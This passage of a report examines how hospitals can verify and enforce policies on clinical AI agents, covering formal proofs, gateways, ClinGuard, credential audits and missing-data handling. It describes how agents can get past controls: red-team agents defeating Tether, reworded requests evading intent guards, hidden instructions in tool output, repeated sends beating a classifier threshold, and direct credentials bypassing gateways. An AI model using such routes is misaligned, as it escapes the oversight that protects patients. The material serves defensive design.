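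       !context.renewal };
```

The engineer then asks the solver two questions:

| Question | What a solution would need | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version allow anything that the old one refuses? | sameChart ∧ confirmed ∧ allergic ∧ renewal | Yes, for example a confirmed renewal of amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy |
| Does the old version allow anything that the new one refuses? | A drug that is both on and not on the allergy list | No, the formula is unsatisfiable |

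The new version is therefore more permissive. If both answers were "no", the two versions would allow exactly the same requests, even if their text differed. Confirming this would be useful after someone tidied a long policy without meaning to change what it allows.

People can easily misjudge whether a change makes a policy more or less permissive. In AWS's example, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and a developer adds a condition to the block that the order must exceed 200 units. The block now covers fewer orders, so an order for 73 limited-edition items gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis shows that the discount rule has become more permissive and that the refund rule has not changed.

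AWS argues that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The comparison shows with certainty which requests the change affects, but not whether those effects are intended, because the formula doesn't include the intention. In the hospital's case, a pharmacist would have to decide whether the patients who gain access to amoxicillin have tolerated it or just have an old prescription that nobody reviewed after their reaction.

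### Proofs over whole sessions

A solver can prove that the policy refuses every order unless `allergiesRead` is true, but it can't prove that the surrounding program sets this value correctly. An engineer can prove the second property by induction, which means showing that it holds at the start and that no single step can break it.

The program keeps R, the set of patients whose allergy lists the agent has received. The property to prove is that, for every patient in R, the agent received that patient's allergy list earlier in the session.

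1. At the start, R is empty, so the statement holds.
2. If the statement holds before a tool call, it also holds afterwards, because the call either leaves R unchanged or adds a patient whose list has just arrived.

The statement therefore holds after any number of calls. The program releases an order only for a patient in R, so it never releases one before that patient's list has arrived. Testing could not establish this because sessions have no maximum length.

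Tether, the system that puts security labels on data, applies this kind of proof to a larger policy. Sistla and colleagues define a policy as safe if no sequence of actions can lead to a bad state:

safe ⇔ for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ, the state after the policy has allowed or refused each one is not bad

They proved seven such properties for a policy of 24 rules. In one of them, the bad state is any in which secret data have entered the agent's working memory. Tether ranks data as public, internal, sensitive or secret, and a hospital might rank psychotherapy notes as secret. The memory takes the highest rank of anything the agent has read. Only reading a local resource or receiving data from the network can raise the memory's rank, and the policy refuses both actions when the data are secret. If the memory starts below "secret", no single action can raise it to "secret", so no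 sequence of actions can either.

Other properties in the set limit where sensitive data may go and prevent the agent from gaining administrator privileges after it has read sensitive or untrusted material. Sistla and colleagues also proved that one policy can require another, and that no local rule can then override a refusal by the required policy. A hospital could use this to let each ward write its own rules within a hospital-wide policy.

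The proofs helped the team develop the policy. A language model proposed rules, the team tried them on recorded agent runs, and the model revised those that blocked too much harmless work. After each revision, the team checked that the seven properties still held. Without this check, repeated loosening could remove a protection that none of the recorded runs tested. Developing a good policy by hand can take much longer. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took about five years.

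Such proofs cover only what must never happen. Tether cannot guarantee that something desirable eventually happens, such as a confirmed antibiotic order reaching the record.

Cedar's own analysis covers one request at a time. Dogwood, an extension AWS introduced in August 2026, lets Cedar rules refer to earlier tool calls. Sistla and colleagues list Dogwood as offering no proofs over whole sequences, but they are comparing it with their own system.

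### When a language model writes the proof

Sistla and colleagues had a language model write Tether's proofs. This is less risky than having a model write the rules, because Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, rejects any step that does not follow. If the model invents a fact or skips a case, the check fails. A proof that passes is as good as one by a mathematician, provided it adds no assumptions and leaves no step as a placeholder. Lean can report either problem.

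If the model fails to find a proof, the policy may still be safe. Sistla and colleagues then have the model look for a counterexample, a sequence of actions that leads to the bad state. Lean can check this too, by running the sequence. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within its budget, whether the policy is safe remains unknown.

A person has to read the theorem's statement, because the kernel doesn't check whether it is the property the hospital wanted. Suppose the hospital wants to prevent the agent from placing any order before it has received the patient's allergy list. If the theorem only rules out orders placed without sending an allergy query, the proof can succeed for a program that allows an order after the query times out. The agent could then order amoxicillin without seeing the patient's allergies.

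The starting conditions need the same attention. The theorem about secret data assumes that the agent's memory contains none at the start. If a hospital put psychotherapy notes into the agent's prompt before the session began, the theorem would not apply. A theorem's starting conditions can also contradict one another. The theorem is then true of every policy, so proving it gives no information about any particular policy.

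Reading a theorem is still much easier than reading the proof or all 24 rules. Tether's property about secret data is only a few lines long and gives the starting condition and the bad state. A clinician would need help with the notation, but could judge a plain-English version and ask about cases such as the timeout.

### Verifying what an agent skill can do

An agent may also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. A hospital might install a skill that summarises discharge letters and declares that it only reads files. Metere proposes a way to prove that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. The proposal has three layers:

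- Static analysis examines the scripts without running them and works out everything they could do. Where it is unsure, it assumes the worst.
- A type system, which checks the program's code before it runs, ensures that the software that carries out the model's tool calls accepts only calls with a declared capability.
- A solver searches all sessions up to a fixed length for any change to the outside world that has no matching approved entry in the log.

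In Metere's example, a skill downloads and summarises web pages. Its declaration lists network access and file reading, but the analysis finds that the skill also writes to a temporary folder. The operator adds that capability to the declaration, and the other two layers then find no problem in sessions of up to 100 steps.

The published software does not implement these methods as Metere describes them. It searches the scripts for known text patterns instead of using static analysis, so it could miss a file-writing function that is not on its list. It uses a run-time check instead of a type system, which can refuse a call but cannot be used to prove anything in advance. It also tries every possible session one by one instead of using a solver. With ten declared capabilities and eight steps, there are 11⁸ (about 214 million) sessions, which a computer can check. Metere's example has three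 capabilities and 100 steps, which gives 4¹⁰⁰ sessions, a 61-digit number, so the published program could not reproduce the result.

All 53 of the software's unit tests pass, but they test these simpler programs, not the stronger methods that the theorems require. Metere says that users can substitute the stronger methods. Until they do, the gap could affect safety, because a skill with the top verification rating no longer needs a person to approve its declared irreversible actions. A hospital that relied on the rating would drop those approvals based largely on a text search.

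The full method would also leave some risks. Metere notes that an agent could reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, that circumstances could change between approval and action, and that someone could pressure a person into approving a harmful request. A skill permitted to create medication orders could also order the wrong dose without exceeding its declared capabilities.

### What every proof assumes

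A proof about a policy treats the rest of the system as given. For the amoxicillin order, the main assumptions are these:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The schema describes the real data | The schema requires an allergy list, but the record system sends none for new patients |
| The adapter, the program that turns a tool call into a request for the engine, fills in the right values | The adapter sets `doctorConfirmed` to true because the agent reported a confirmation |
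| The enforcement point sends every order to the engine and obeys the verdict | An order reaches the record by another route, or goes through after a refusal |
| The data are true | The patient's penicillin reaction appears only in a scanned letter |
| The checking software works | The solver, the compiler or Lean's kernel has a bug |

Palumbo and colleagues state several of these assumptions for FORGE, their Datalog system. Its guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts given to the policy are accurate, which they call "faithful observation". They also assume that the policy expresses what the user wants.

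Some of the adapter's values come from the agent, so the adapter needs close checking. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call. In the amoxicillin rules, `drugClass` should come from the hospital's drug database. If the adapter copied it from the tool call instead, an agent that mislabelled amoxicillin as a different kind of antibiotic would get past the allergy rule, even though the solver's proof would still be correct.

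Tether's theorems concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", so its guarantees depend on a separate component that works out which of these a real command performs. Sistla and colleagues tested that component by generating chains of file operations whose correct descriptions they knew, carrying them out with many different commands, and checking the component's results against those descriptions. They also had an agent try to defeat the whole system on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the system, as the team fixed gaps such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they could not have revealed these gaps.

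A hospital could test its adapter in a similar way. Engineers would generate orders for which they already know the patient, the drug class and whether the doctor has confirmed. They would send these orders through the real software and compare each request it builds with the correct one.

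## Where the check sits between agent and health record

A policy engine can't stop an order that never reaches it, so proofs about a policy hold in practice only if every order passes through the enforcement point. That depends on where the hospital puts the enforcement point and what else the agent can connect to.

### Three places to stop an order

A hospital can check the amoxicillin order in the agent's code, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the record system. The information available to the check differs in each place.

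| Place | Information available to the check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | The doctor's messages, the agent's plan, its tool calls and its draft reply | Anything the agent does after a bug or an update disables the check |
| A gateway for tool calls | The name and arguments of each call, the user's identity and earlier calls | The conversation, and any action that takes another route |
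| The record system | Every change that any person or program makes, and the patient's current data | The reason for the order, and whether an agent made it if the agent uses the doctor's login |

If the doctor writes "let's wait for the throat swab" and the agent prepares the order anyway, a check in the agent's code could compare the order with that message. A gateway receives only the order, so it needs to receive the doctor's confirmation separately. The record system can compare the order with the current allergy list. But if the agent logs in as the doctor, the record system can't distinguish the agent's orders from the doctor's own, so it can't apply a stricter rule to the agent.

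Only the check in the agent's code can also block a false statement to the doctor. But this check is part of the program it restricts, so a developer who rewrites the agent may disable the check without noticing.

### Rules inside IBM's agent

CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, has its rules inside the agent. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, demonstrated a policy layer for it that acts at five points:

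- An intent guard ends the task before the agent starts if the user's request matches a forbidden one.
- A playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt.
- A tool guide adds instructions or warnings to the descriptions of the tools.
- Tool approval pauses the task when the agent is about to call a sensitive tool, until a person agrees.
- An output formatter puts the final answer into a set form.

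The intent guard and tool approval can stop an action, but the playbook and the tool guide can't because they work through the prompt. In the demonstration, the intent guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. The guard recognises requests by keywords or similar meaning, and a reworded request then gets past it. Tool approval checks the tools in the code the agent has written, so it still pauses the task before the agent deletes a database. An operator can also make approvals automatic, so that no person reviews the action.

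The healthcare demonstration is a search for nearby primary care doctors and doesn't involve a patient's record. At a user's request, the agent follows a playbook to look up the user's insurance, convert "primary care" into the insurer's internal code, and search page by page until it has found 14 doctors in the insurer's network.

Shlomov and colleagues also measured how often the agent completed its tasks with and without the policy layer. On 27 health insurance tasks, the layer raised the success rate from 75% to 100% with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and from 81% to 96% with Claude Opus 4.5. On 26 office tasks, the open model's rate rose from 49.2% to 82.3%. The rules made the agent more useful, but these figures don't measure how many forbidden actions it attempted or how many the layer stopped. Some rules, such as a warning about a service that often returned errors, also seem to address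 failures on these same tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

### Amazon's gateway and an appointment agent

AgentCore Policy, a commercial product from AWS, puts the check at a gateway. It has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A customer attaches a policy engine to a gateway, which then evaluates each tool call before letting it through. AWS argues that security engineers should treat the language model as an untrusted actor, because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance.

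AWS illustrates the product with an agent that looks up immunisation records and books appointments. AWS keeps the rules out of the agent because, according to its account reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an agent with rules scattered through its code is only as safe as that code, and an auditor has to read a large program to find the rules.

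The agent has four tools, which fetch a patient's record, search immunisations, list free appointments and book one. The main rule lets a patient fetch a record only if the patient identifier in the tool call matches the one in the patient's login, which the model can't alter. In the test, the user is logged in as `adult-patient-001`. A request for that patient's record succeeds, and one for `pediatric-patient-001` fails because no rule permits it. On its own, the rule would also refuse a parent's request for their child's record.

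A gateway can still allow requests it should block. AWS wants the agent to list appointments only between 9 am and 9 pm, so its rule forbids requests when the hour is below 9 or above 21. But at 21:30 the hour is still 21, so the rule allows requests for almost an hour after the 9 pm cutoff. AWS tested the rule only at 14:00 and 03:00, which could not reveal the error.

The other problem is in the booking tool. The gateway can check that the user has permission to book, but it can't check which patient the appointment is for, because the tool's only listed argument is a date and time. The booking software might take the patient's identity from the login. If it doesn't, no rule at the gateway can make up for the missing argument. A hospital should therefore review the tools' arguments together with the rules.

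In June 2026, AWS extended the gateway to run classifiers on tool call inputs and on the results returned to the agent, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The classifiers look for sensitive data and for instructions hidden in content. They can make mistakes, but the gateway is a good place for them because it handles the record's contents before the agent reads them.

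The gateway also accepts rules in Dogwood, the language that lets Cedar rules refer to earlier tool calls. A hospital could use it to require that the agent read the allergy list before ordering a drug, without writing its own program to track what the agent has read. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that rules about earlier calls don't support Cedar's automated analysis, so a solver can't check whether they would allow an unconfirmed order. Agents also send several calls at once, and a rule that works when calls arrive one by one can fail when they overlap. For example, if an agent sends the allergy query and the order together, a rule that requires only an earlier query could let the order through before the list arrives.

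A gateway can also run without blocking anything. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode, in which the gateway records what it would have decided. This mode is useful for trying out a rule, but if a hospital forgets to switch to enforcement, the gateway will keep letting through requests that it logs as refusals.

### A further limit at the data store

Errors at the gateway do less harm if the system behind it enforces its own limits. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS post carried by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes such an arrangement for an agent that queries a shared data store. A program exchanges the user's login token for a narrower one that covers only that user's organisation. After the gateway checks the tool call, the query runs with the narrower token, and the data store returns only the rows and columns that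 the user may see.

A gateway rule might mistakenly allow a request for every patient on a ward. If the data store limits the token to patient 417, the query would still return only that patient's data. This works only if the token carries the user's rights. If the agent queries the store through one shared account with access to every patient, the store can't apply the user's limits and would return data for the whole ward.

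### One referral through ClinGuard

ClinGuard, the framework from Duke University, separates the agent from the software that carries out its actions. The agent has no permission to change anything. It submits proposals, coded checks evaluate them, and small programs called connectors carry out those that pass.

In the worked example by Wu and colleagues, a doctor orders a patient's discharge to a skilled nursing facility, and the agent prepares the referral. ClinGuard first freezes a snapshot of the relevant data, including the patient's current medicines, the latest kidney test and the discharge documents. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if any data in the snapshot change. The agent then submits a structured proposal that is tied to the hash and names a source for each claim.

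The snapshot lets an auditor repeat the decision later on the same facts, but the checks miss anything staff add to the record afterwards. If a nurse records a new allergy a minute later, ClinGuard would need a new snapshot to use it.

The proposal must pass five gates in order, and the first failure stops the sequence.

| Gate | What it checks | Result for this referral |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and privacy | Whether the agent may act on this patient's data with the permissions it has inherited | Pass |
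| 2. Evidence | Whether every claim points to a source | Pass |
| 3. Pathway and policy | Whether the required steps are complete and no rule prohibits the action | Fail, because a screening form is missing |
| 4. Completeness | Whether the proposal is complete and consistent enough to carry out | Not reached |
| 5. Risk and responsibility | Whether the action has a named owner and the necessary sign-off | Not reached |

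The missing form is a preadmission screening that certain patients need before they enter a nursing facility. The hospital's procedure requires it before staff send a referral, so the verdict is "revise". ClinGuard sends the agent an instruction to attach the form and drafts a task for staff to fill it out.

The other three verdicts are "veto", "escalate" and "approve". "Veto" blocks a step that the rules prohibit, such as recording that a facility has accepted the patient before anyone has sent the referral. "Escalate" passes the case to a named reviewer. It accompanies a veto, and also applies when the software can't settle a clinical term such as "unstable" with enough confidence. "Approve" requires the proposal to pass all five gates.

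If staff added the form and a case manager signed the referral, ClinGuard could approve a new proposal. It would then convert the proposal into exact actions, compute their hash and sign the hash. A connector with only the permissions required for those actions would send the referral. If someone changed the destination after the approval, the hash would no longer match, and the connector would not be authorised to send the referral.

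ClinGuard is a proof of concept. Wu and colleagues tested its gates on retrospective hospital records and synthetic patients, not in live care. The checks typically added about a tenth of a second to a process that took about 25 seconds, most of it the model's response time. No referral in these tests reached approval, partly because the data lacked the screening forms, and the connectors that would write to a commercial record system exist only as a specification. The tests therefore show that the gates can stop a referral, but not that an approved one can pass through them into a record. Three of the five authors are named as inventors on a patent application for the system.

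### The Clinical Harness proposal

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check on larger units of work. It divides medical AI into "skills", such as estimating bone density from a CT scan. Each skill has a card that records its intended patients, required inputs, evidence, known failures and need for human review. When an agent proposes to use a skill, the harness decides whether the card and the patient's stage of care allow it.

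The design has four layers. Guardrails check the inputs and require a clinician's confirmation for high-risk decisions. A registry holds each skill's card and blocks any skill without one. The third layer moves the patient through a fixed map of permitted steps, and the fourth keeps the audit log and monitors results.

The paper's example is osteoporosis care. A CT scan suggests that a patient is at high risk, so the harness starts patient education, diagnostic support and a fracture-risk estimate in parallel. Another skill combines the results into a proposed treatment, which a clinician accepts, changes or rejects. If the scanner settings had fallen outside the range on the first skill's card, the harness would have blocked the estimate at the start. A gateway rule about drug orders would not catch that error, because the order could be valid in every field and still be based on a bad scan.

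Xu and colleagues call their nine skills "an architectural specification" and don't claim that all nine exist as validated software. The harness checks the use of skills rather than every change to the record, so a skill with its own connection to the record could meet its card's conditions and then write something unexpected. A hospital would still need a check at the gateway or in the record system.

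| System | Status | Where the check sits | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy | Product | At a gateway between agent and tools | Each tool call |
| CUGA's policy layer | Demonstration | Inside the agent | Requests, tool calls and replies |
| ClinGuard | Proof of concept on retrospective and synthetic records | Between the agent's proposal and the connectors | Each proposed change |
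| Clinical Harness | Design | Between the agent and registered skills | Each use of a skill |

### Complete mediation as a question about credentials

Complete mediation means that every action goes through the check and no other route exists. A hospital can apply this to a clinical agent by asking whether the agent holds, or can obtain, any credential that would let it reach the record without going through the check. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity.

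Even if the gateway checks every order it receives, the agent can send the amoxicillin order straight to the record system if it also holds the doctor's login token and the record system accepts that token from any program. The agent may never do so, but the gateway can't prevent it. To block this route, the hospital can give the agent a token that only the gateway accepts, and keep the token for the record system inside the gateway. It can also set the record system to refuse connections from the agent's machine.

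Other routes are easier to overlook. An agent that writes monthly summaries may have a password for the reporting database. An agent that can run commands may be able to read any password stored on its machine. It may also be able to ask another agent with wider access to act for it. And if an old interface accepts messages from any computer on the hospital's network, the agent doesn't need a credential to use it.

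Someone therefore has to list every credential the agent can reach, find out what each one gives access to, and confirm that every route to the record goes through the check. The list goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool or stores a key on the machine.

### Keys and settings in a fleet of nine agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) shows how easily such credentials accumulate. It describes nine agents that Commure, a healthcare technology company, ran in production, with roles in research, operations and security. Maiti is Commure's vice president of trust and also runs a security firm, so this is a company officer's account, not an independent audit.

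An audit in March 2026 found 12 keys on one agent's machine in the shell startup file, which holds settings that load when a user opens a command line. On two machines, any program could read the configuration file that held the agent's credentials. The company corrected the four most serious findings the same day, but less serious ones, involving tokens in working folders, were still open in the report. Six of the nine machines had no findings above the lowest severity.

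The machines also ran different versions of the same software, and some had security settings that others lacked. The company's standard setup had restricted access to credential files since February, but the audit still found exposed files in March. A hospital therefore has to inspect the running machines, because a secure standard setup doesn't show that they still follow it.

Maiti identifies two types of key in the startup file, one for a code repository and one for a model service, and doesn't report that any of the 12 keys opened a patient record. But storing keys this way in a hospital would defeat complete mediation if one of them belonged to the record system.

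Maiti proposes four layers of defence:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the operating system, so that commands it runs can't affect other agents.
- A proxy holds the credentials. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer, so the agent never has the key.
- A network rule lets each agent connect only to a list of approved destinations.
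- Labels in the prompt mark which content is untrusted, and messages carry a verified record of who sent them.

The proxy and the network rule matter most for complete mediation, because the proxy removes the agent's keys and the network rule removes its other routes. Neither is enough alone. A proxy that forwarded every request would hide the key but still let the agent order any drug for any patient, so the proxy must also consult the policy engine. The network rule controls where data go but not what they contain. Maiti calls the labels the most brittle of the four layers, since they depend on the model following instructions.

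The abstract says the company deployed this architecture, but a later section calls it the "current migration target" and says gaps in credentials, network access and isolation remain. The machines described in March logged outgoing connections and filtered domain names but had no list of approved destinations for each agent. The report describes 90 days of improvements, but its three machine setups date from 3 February to 9 March, a span of 34 days. Its audit findings are useful evidence of what can go wrong, but it offers much less evidence that the full design works.

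Another AI agent, which had access to all nine machines, did the audit. Maiti acknowledges that this access makes it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company records the audit agent's actions in logs that the agent can't alter, and Maiti suggests that future versions use separate systems to find problems and to fix them.

### Agents that never reach the gateway

Even a perfect gateway constrains only the agents whose traffic goes through it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states this condition in its promise to intercept agent traffic "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateways". If a department buys a separate scheduling agent and connects it directly to the record, the hospital's rules won't apply to it. The same may be true of an agent the record vendor builds into its own software. ClinGuard is designed to check vendors' tools as well, but only if the tool submits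 its output as a proposal before anything changes.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A gateway checks only the agents connected to it, so the system that an outside agent reaches must itself block that agent.

A check in the record system is therefore the most complete, but hospitals often have little control over that system. According to Wu and colleagues, vendors generally offer standard ways to read records but restrict the ability to place orders, create tasks or send referrals. Hospitals have to negotiate permission for these actions by contract. Some vendors allow them only through their own application platforms, which have separate certification processes. Some departmental systems have no modern interface at all.

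These restrictions help with complete mediation, because an agent with no write access can't change the record, whatever rules it breaks. They also make it harder to build a good check. If the vendor doesn't let outside software place orders, a gateway has no orders to release, and the hospital may instead turn to an agent that clicks through the doctor's screens, bypassing any check on FHIR requests.

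Wu and colleagues require a hospital to confirm write access for every type of action ClinGuard is supposed to perform before deploying it. If the vendor allows referrals but not drug orders, for example, the hospital could let the agent send approved referrals and keep prescriptions as drafts for a doctor to enter.

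## Missing data, wrongful denials and emergency access

A policy engine can apply a well-written rule correctly to every order and still give the wrong verdict, because the facts it reads may be false, out of date or absent. If a clerk enters another patient's penicillin allergy in patient 417's record, the allergy rule blocks a drug that patient 417 could safely take. If patient 417 reacted to penicillin last night and nobody has recorded the reaction yet, the rule allows the drug. If the record contains no allergy list at all, the verdict depends on how the author wrote the rule.

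### Where an attribute comes from

A hospital can judge how far to trust an attribute partly by where it came from. The last column of this table is based on judgement, not measurement.

| Origin | Example | How it can be wrong | How far a rule can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | The doctor's login and role | Colleagues share a login, or a role outlasts the job | High, if the hospital keeps roles up to date |
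| Structured record | The allergy list or the latest kidney test | The entry is wrong, old or missing | Good evidence of what staff recorded, weaker evidence of the patient's condition |
| Free text read by a model | "Rash after penicillin" in a scanned letter | The letter is wrong, or the model misreads it | Only with a known error rate and a person to settle doubtful cases |
| The agent's own claim | "The doctor has agreed" | The agent is mistaken, or hidden instructions have misled it | Not at all, until another source confirms it |

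Language models do not reliably separate commands from data, as AWS points out, so text hidden in a tool's output can change what an agent claims next.

Some values that the agent supplies are still safe to use. An example policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets only a user called John process refunds, and only below $500. The policy can rely on the amount in the agent's tool call because the refund tool pays that amount, so an agent that understates it pays a smaller refund. A rule can rely on the dose in a prescription for the same reason, but not on a patient's weight supplied by the agent, because a false weight doesn't change the patient and could make a dangerous dose look safe. Rules can therefore use arguments that determine what the tool does, but the hospital's software should look up any fact about the patient for itself.

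### Turning "unstable" into numbers

Many clinical rules depend on a concept that no single field records. A hospital might forbid an agent to arrange the transfer of a patient who is haemodynamically unstable, meaning that the circulation may not supply the organs reliably. ClinGuard replaces this concept with measurements. In the definition that Wu and colleagues publish, a patient is unstable if any of these is true:

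- Mean arterial pressure has been below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes.
- The patient is receiving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.
- The most recent blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, is at least 4 mmol/L.

Clinicians usually estimate mean arterial pressure as the lower blood pressure number plus a third of the difference between the two numbers. A reading of 90/50 gives about 63, which is below the limit.

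These measurements miss some unstable patients. Someone who normally has a mean pressure of 100 may be unstable at 70, and someone who is bleeding can keep a normal pressure for a while because the heart beats faster. The time condition also requires frequent readings. On a ward where nurses measure blood pressure every four hours, the record cannot show whether a low pressure lasted 15 minutes. The definition sets no age limit on the lactate test, so a normal result from three days ago can still count as the most recent. It will also label some stable patients unstable, since lactate can rise for other reasons, such as a seizure.

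The handling of missing data has another gap. ClinGuard returns "unknown", and refers the case to the attending physician, only if both the blood pressure and the vasopressor data are missing. Suppose a patient has no recorded blood pressure or lactate, and the medication record shows no vasopressor. None of the three signs is present, but the result is not "unknown" either, because the vasopressor data exist. Read literally, the definition means this patient counts as stable without a blood pressure reading. Another part of the software may catch this, since Wu and colleagues require that unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval.

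Their testing procedure could also expose it. Before a definition can block anything, it must pass three kinds of test: cases it must catch, legitimate cases it must let through, and cases where it must abstain because the data don't settle the question. A patient with no blood pressure readings belongs in the third group.

### When a model reads the notes

If the measurements are missing, ClinGuard can use a "concept resolver", a program that reads the notes and labels the patient stable, unstable or unknown. The program might match keywords to medical terms or use a small language model. Each label has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software changes any label that scores below 0.9 to "unknown". For example, if the program read "BP soft overnight, responded to fluids" and labelled the patient stable with a score of 0.7, the label would change to "unknown" and the case would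 go to a person.

Wu and colleagues describe 0.9 as a cautious starting value and have not yet calibrated it on a hospital's own data, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the label is right nine times out of ten. To calibrate it, a hospital would first run the program in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Clinicians who did not write the procedure would then judge a sample of cases, with extra ones from near the cutoff. The procedure's owner would then choose a cutoff that balances needless referrals against misses.

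Wu and colleagues suggest a few hundred cases per procedure and unit as a working minimum. That may be too few to measure how often the program misses unstable patients. If 2% of 300 patients are unstable, the sample contains only six of them. Even if the program catches all six, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

### A classifier inside a Cedar rule

A rule can also call a classifier directly. With Bedrock Guardrails, the classifiers AWS added to its gateway, the engine requests a score during evaluation and compares it with the rule's threshold.

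In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested a rule that blocks a message if its violence score exceeds 0.2, the default threshold. The gateway blocked an English death threat and let a greeting through. But when Jinno sent the same Japanese threat four times in one configuration, the gateway blocked it three times and let it through once. Jinno suggests that the score probably varies slightly and was close to the threshold.

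Cedar applies this rule deterministically, always blocking a score of 0.21 and never blocking 0.19, but the same message can receive either score. A solver could prove that every score above 0.2 leads to a refusal, but not that every threat scores above 0.2. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often the gateway blocks this message, but if it did so 75% of the time, someone who sent it four times would have a 68% chance of getting it through at least once.

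Wrongful blocking also matters in a hospital, because clinical text often describes injuries and threats. An emergency department's note about a stabbing might score high for violence, and a gateway that blocked it would keep the agent from information it needs. Jinno recommends first logging scores without blocking anything, then choosing a threshold. A hospital could do this with its own notes, and should store the scores so that an auditor can repeat each decision.

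Jinno also found that a guardrail rule covering two language models refused every request to one of them, including harmless ones, and reported that an attribute was missing. The gateway had accepted the rule as active. Using a separate rule for each model fixed the problem. Ordinary Cedar instead skips a prohibition when an attribute is missing, so a hospital that uses both kinds of rule needs to test how each handles missing data.

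### 674 referrals and no approvals

ClinGuard's own bench test shows how missing records can stop a system from approving anything. Wu and colleagues ran 674 referrals to nursing facilities through its checks, and every one was either vetoed or passed to a person. About one in five had a violation serious enough for a hard block.

The agent often responded well to the checks, and its revisions resolved 1,361 violations. But it couldn't supply the preadmission screening forms or some records of insurance coverage and contact details, because the data didn't contain them. Wu and colleagues list these gaps among the reasons referrals were stopped, without saying how many each one stopped.

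A screening form that is missing from the data may still exist. A nurse may have completed it on paper or in an outside portal that the record system cannot read. The facility does need the form, so the rule is correct, but the refusal is wrong because the patient has one.

The missing forms also prevented Wu and colleagues from measuring wrongful denials. They took 200 proposals based on synthetic patients, removed the agent's claim that the form existed, and checked whether the software detected the change. The rule about the form had already fired on all 200 unaltered proposals, so the test could not show how often it would block a complete referral. These results do not show that ClinGuard would refuse everything in a hospital with better records. Wu and colleagues advise each new hospital to find out first which required documents the software can reliably detect.

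### Allow, deny or review

A third verdict lets the engine distinguish a prohibited action from one it lacks the evidence to approve. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, built software for company agents that works this way. It chooses the first verdict that applies:

1. Deny, if any rule prohibits the action.
2. Review, if a rule requires a person's decision, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action.
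3. Allow, in all other cases.

The amoxicillin order would be denied if the patient had a recorded penicillin allergy, and sent to a person if the allergy list were missing. It would go through if the list were present and showed no matching allergy, and the doctor had given confirmation. An action that no rule covers would also go to a person, whereas default deny would refuse it.

Each rule specifies the type of evidence it needs, so extra evidence of another type cannot make up for a missing document. For example, three notes that mention "no known allergies" would not replace the allergy list. The software also scores each piece of evidence on qualities such as how authoritative and current it is and whether it has a valid signature.

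Mohsenzadegan and colleagues claim that removing evidence can never turn a review into an approval, so an agent gains nothing by leaving evidence out. This seems wrong for evidence that counts against an action. Suppose an agent submits a clinic letter reporting no allergies and a later note describing a reaction to penicillin. The software detects the contradiction and requires a review. If the agent leaves out the note, the software finds no contradiction and may accept the letter. A hospital can prevent this by having its own software collect the evidence, so that the agent does not choose what to submit.

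Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases, including some from healthcare, and it never allowed an action that the answer key said to stop. This result largely reflects the test's design, because the answer key used the same ideas about evidence and review as VeriWeave. A separate test on 150 constructed cases, none of them clinical, is more informative. Two people independently judged every case and always agreed. VeriWeave sent 30 of the 80 actions they would have allowed to review. It allowed none of the 70 they would not have allowed, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be about 4%.

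The policy behind these reviews was more cautious than the two reviewers. Open Policy Agent and Cedar made the same 30 errors with equivalent policies. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, made only four errors and also allowed nothing it should have stopped. In three of those errors, it sent a prohibited action to review, where a person would have had to notice the problem.

If a hospital's agent made 400 harmless requests a day and the engine sent the same share to review, staff would have 150 needless reviews a day, which would take five hours at two minutes each. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue that teams with too many requests to review will start to approve them mechanically or bypass the check, but did not measure this.

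### Failing closed and failing open

A hospital also has to decide what happens when the check breaks down. A system that fails closed blocks actions until the check works again, and one that fails open lets them through. ClinGuard fails closed, authorising no change to the record if it cannot verify the version of a policy, reach the component that authorises actions or write to its log. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital then depends on ClinGuard being available and needs a plan for outages.

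The better choice depends on what a delay would cost. Let q be the share of waiting orders that would cause harm, H the harm from one such order, and D the harm from delaying a good order. Failing closed does less harm overall if:

q × H > (1 − q) × D

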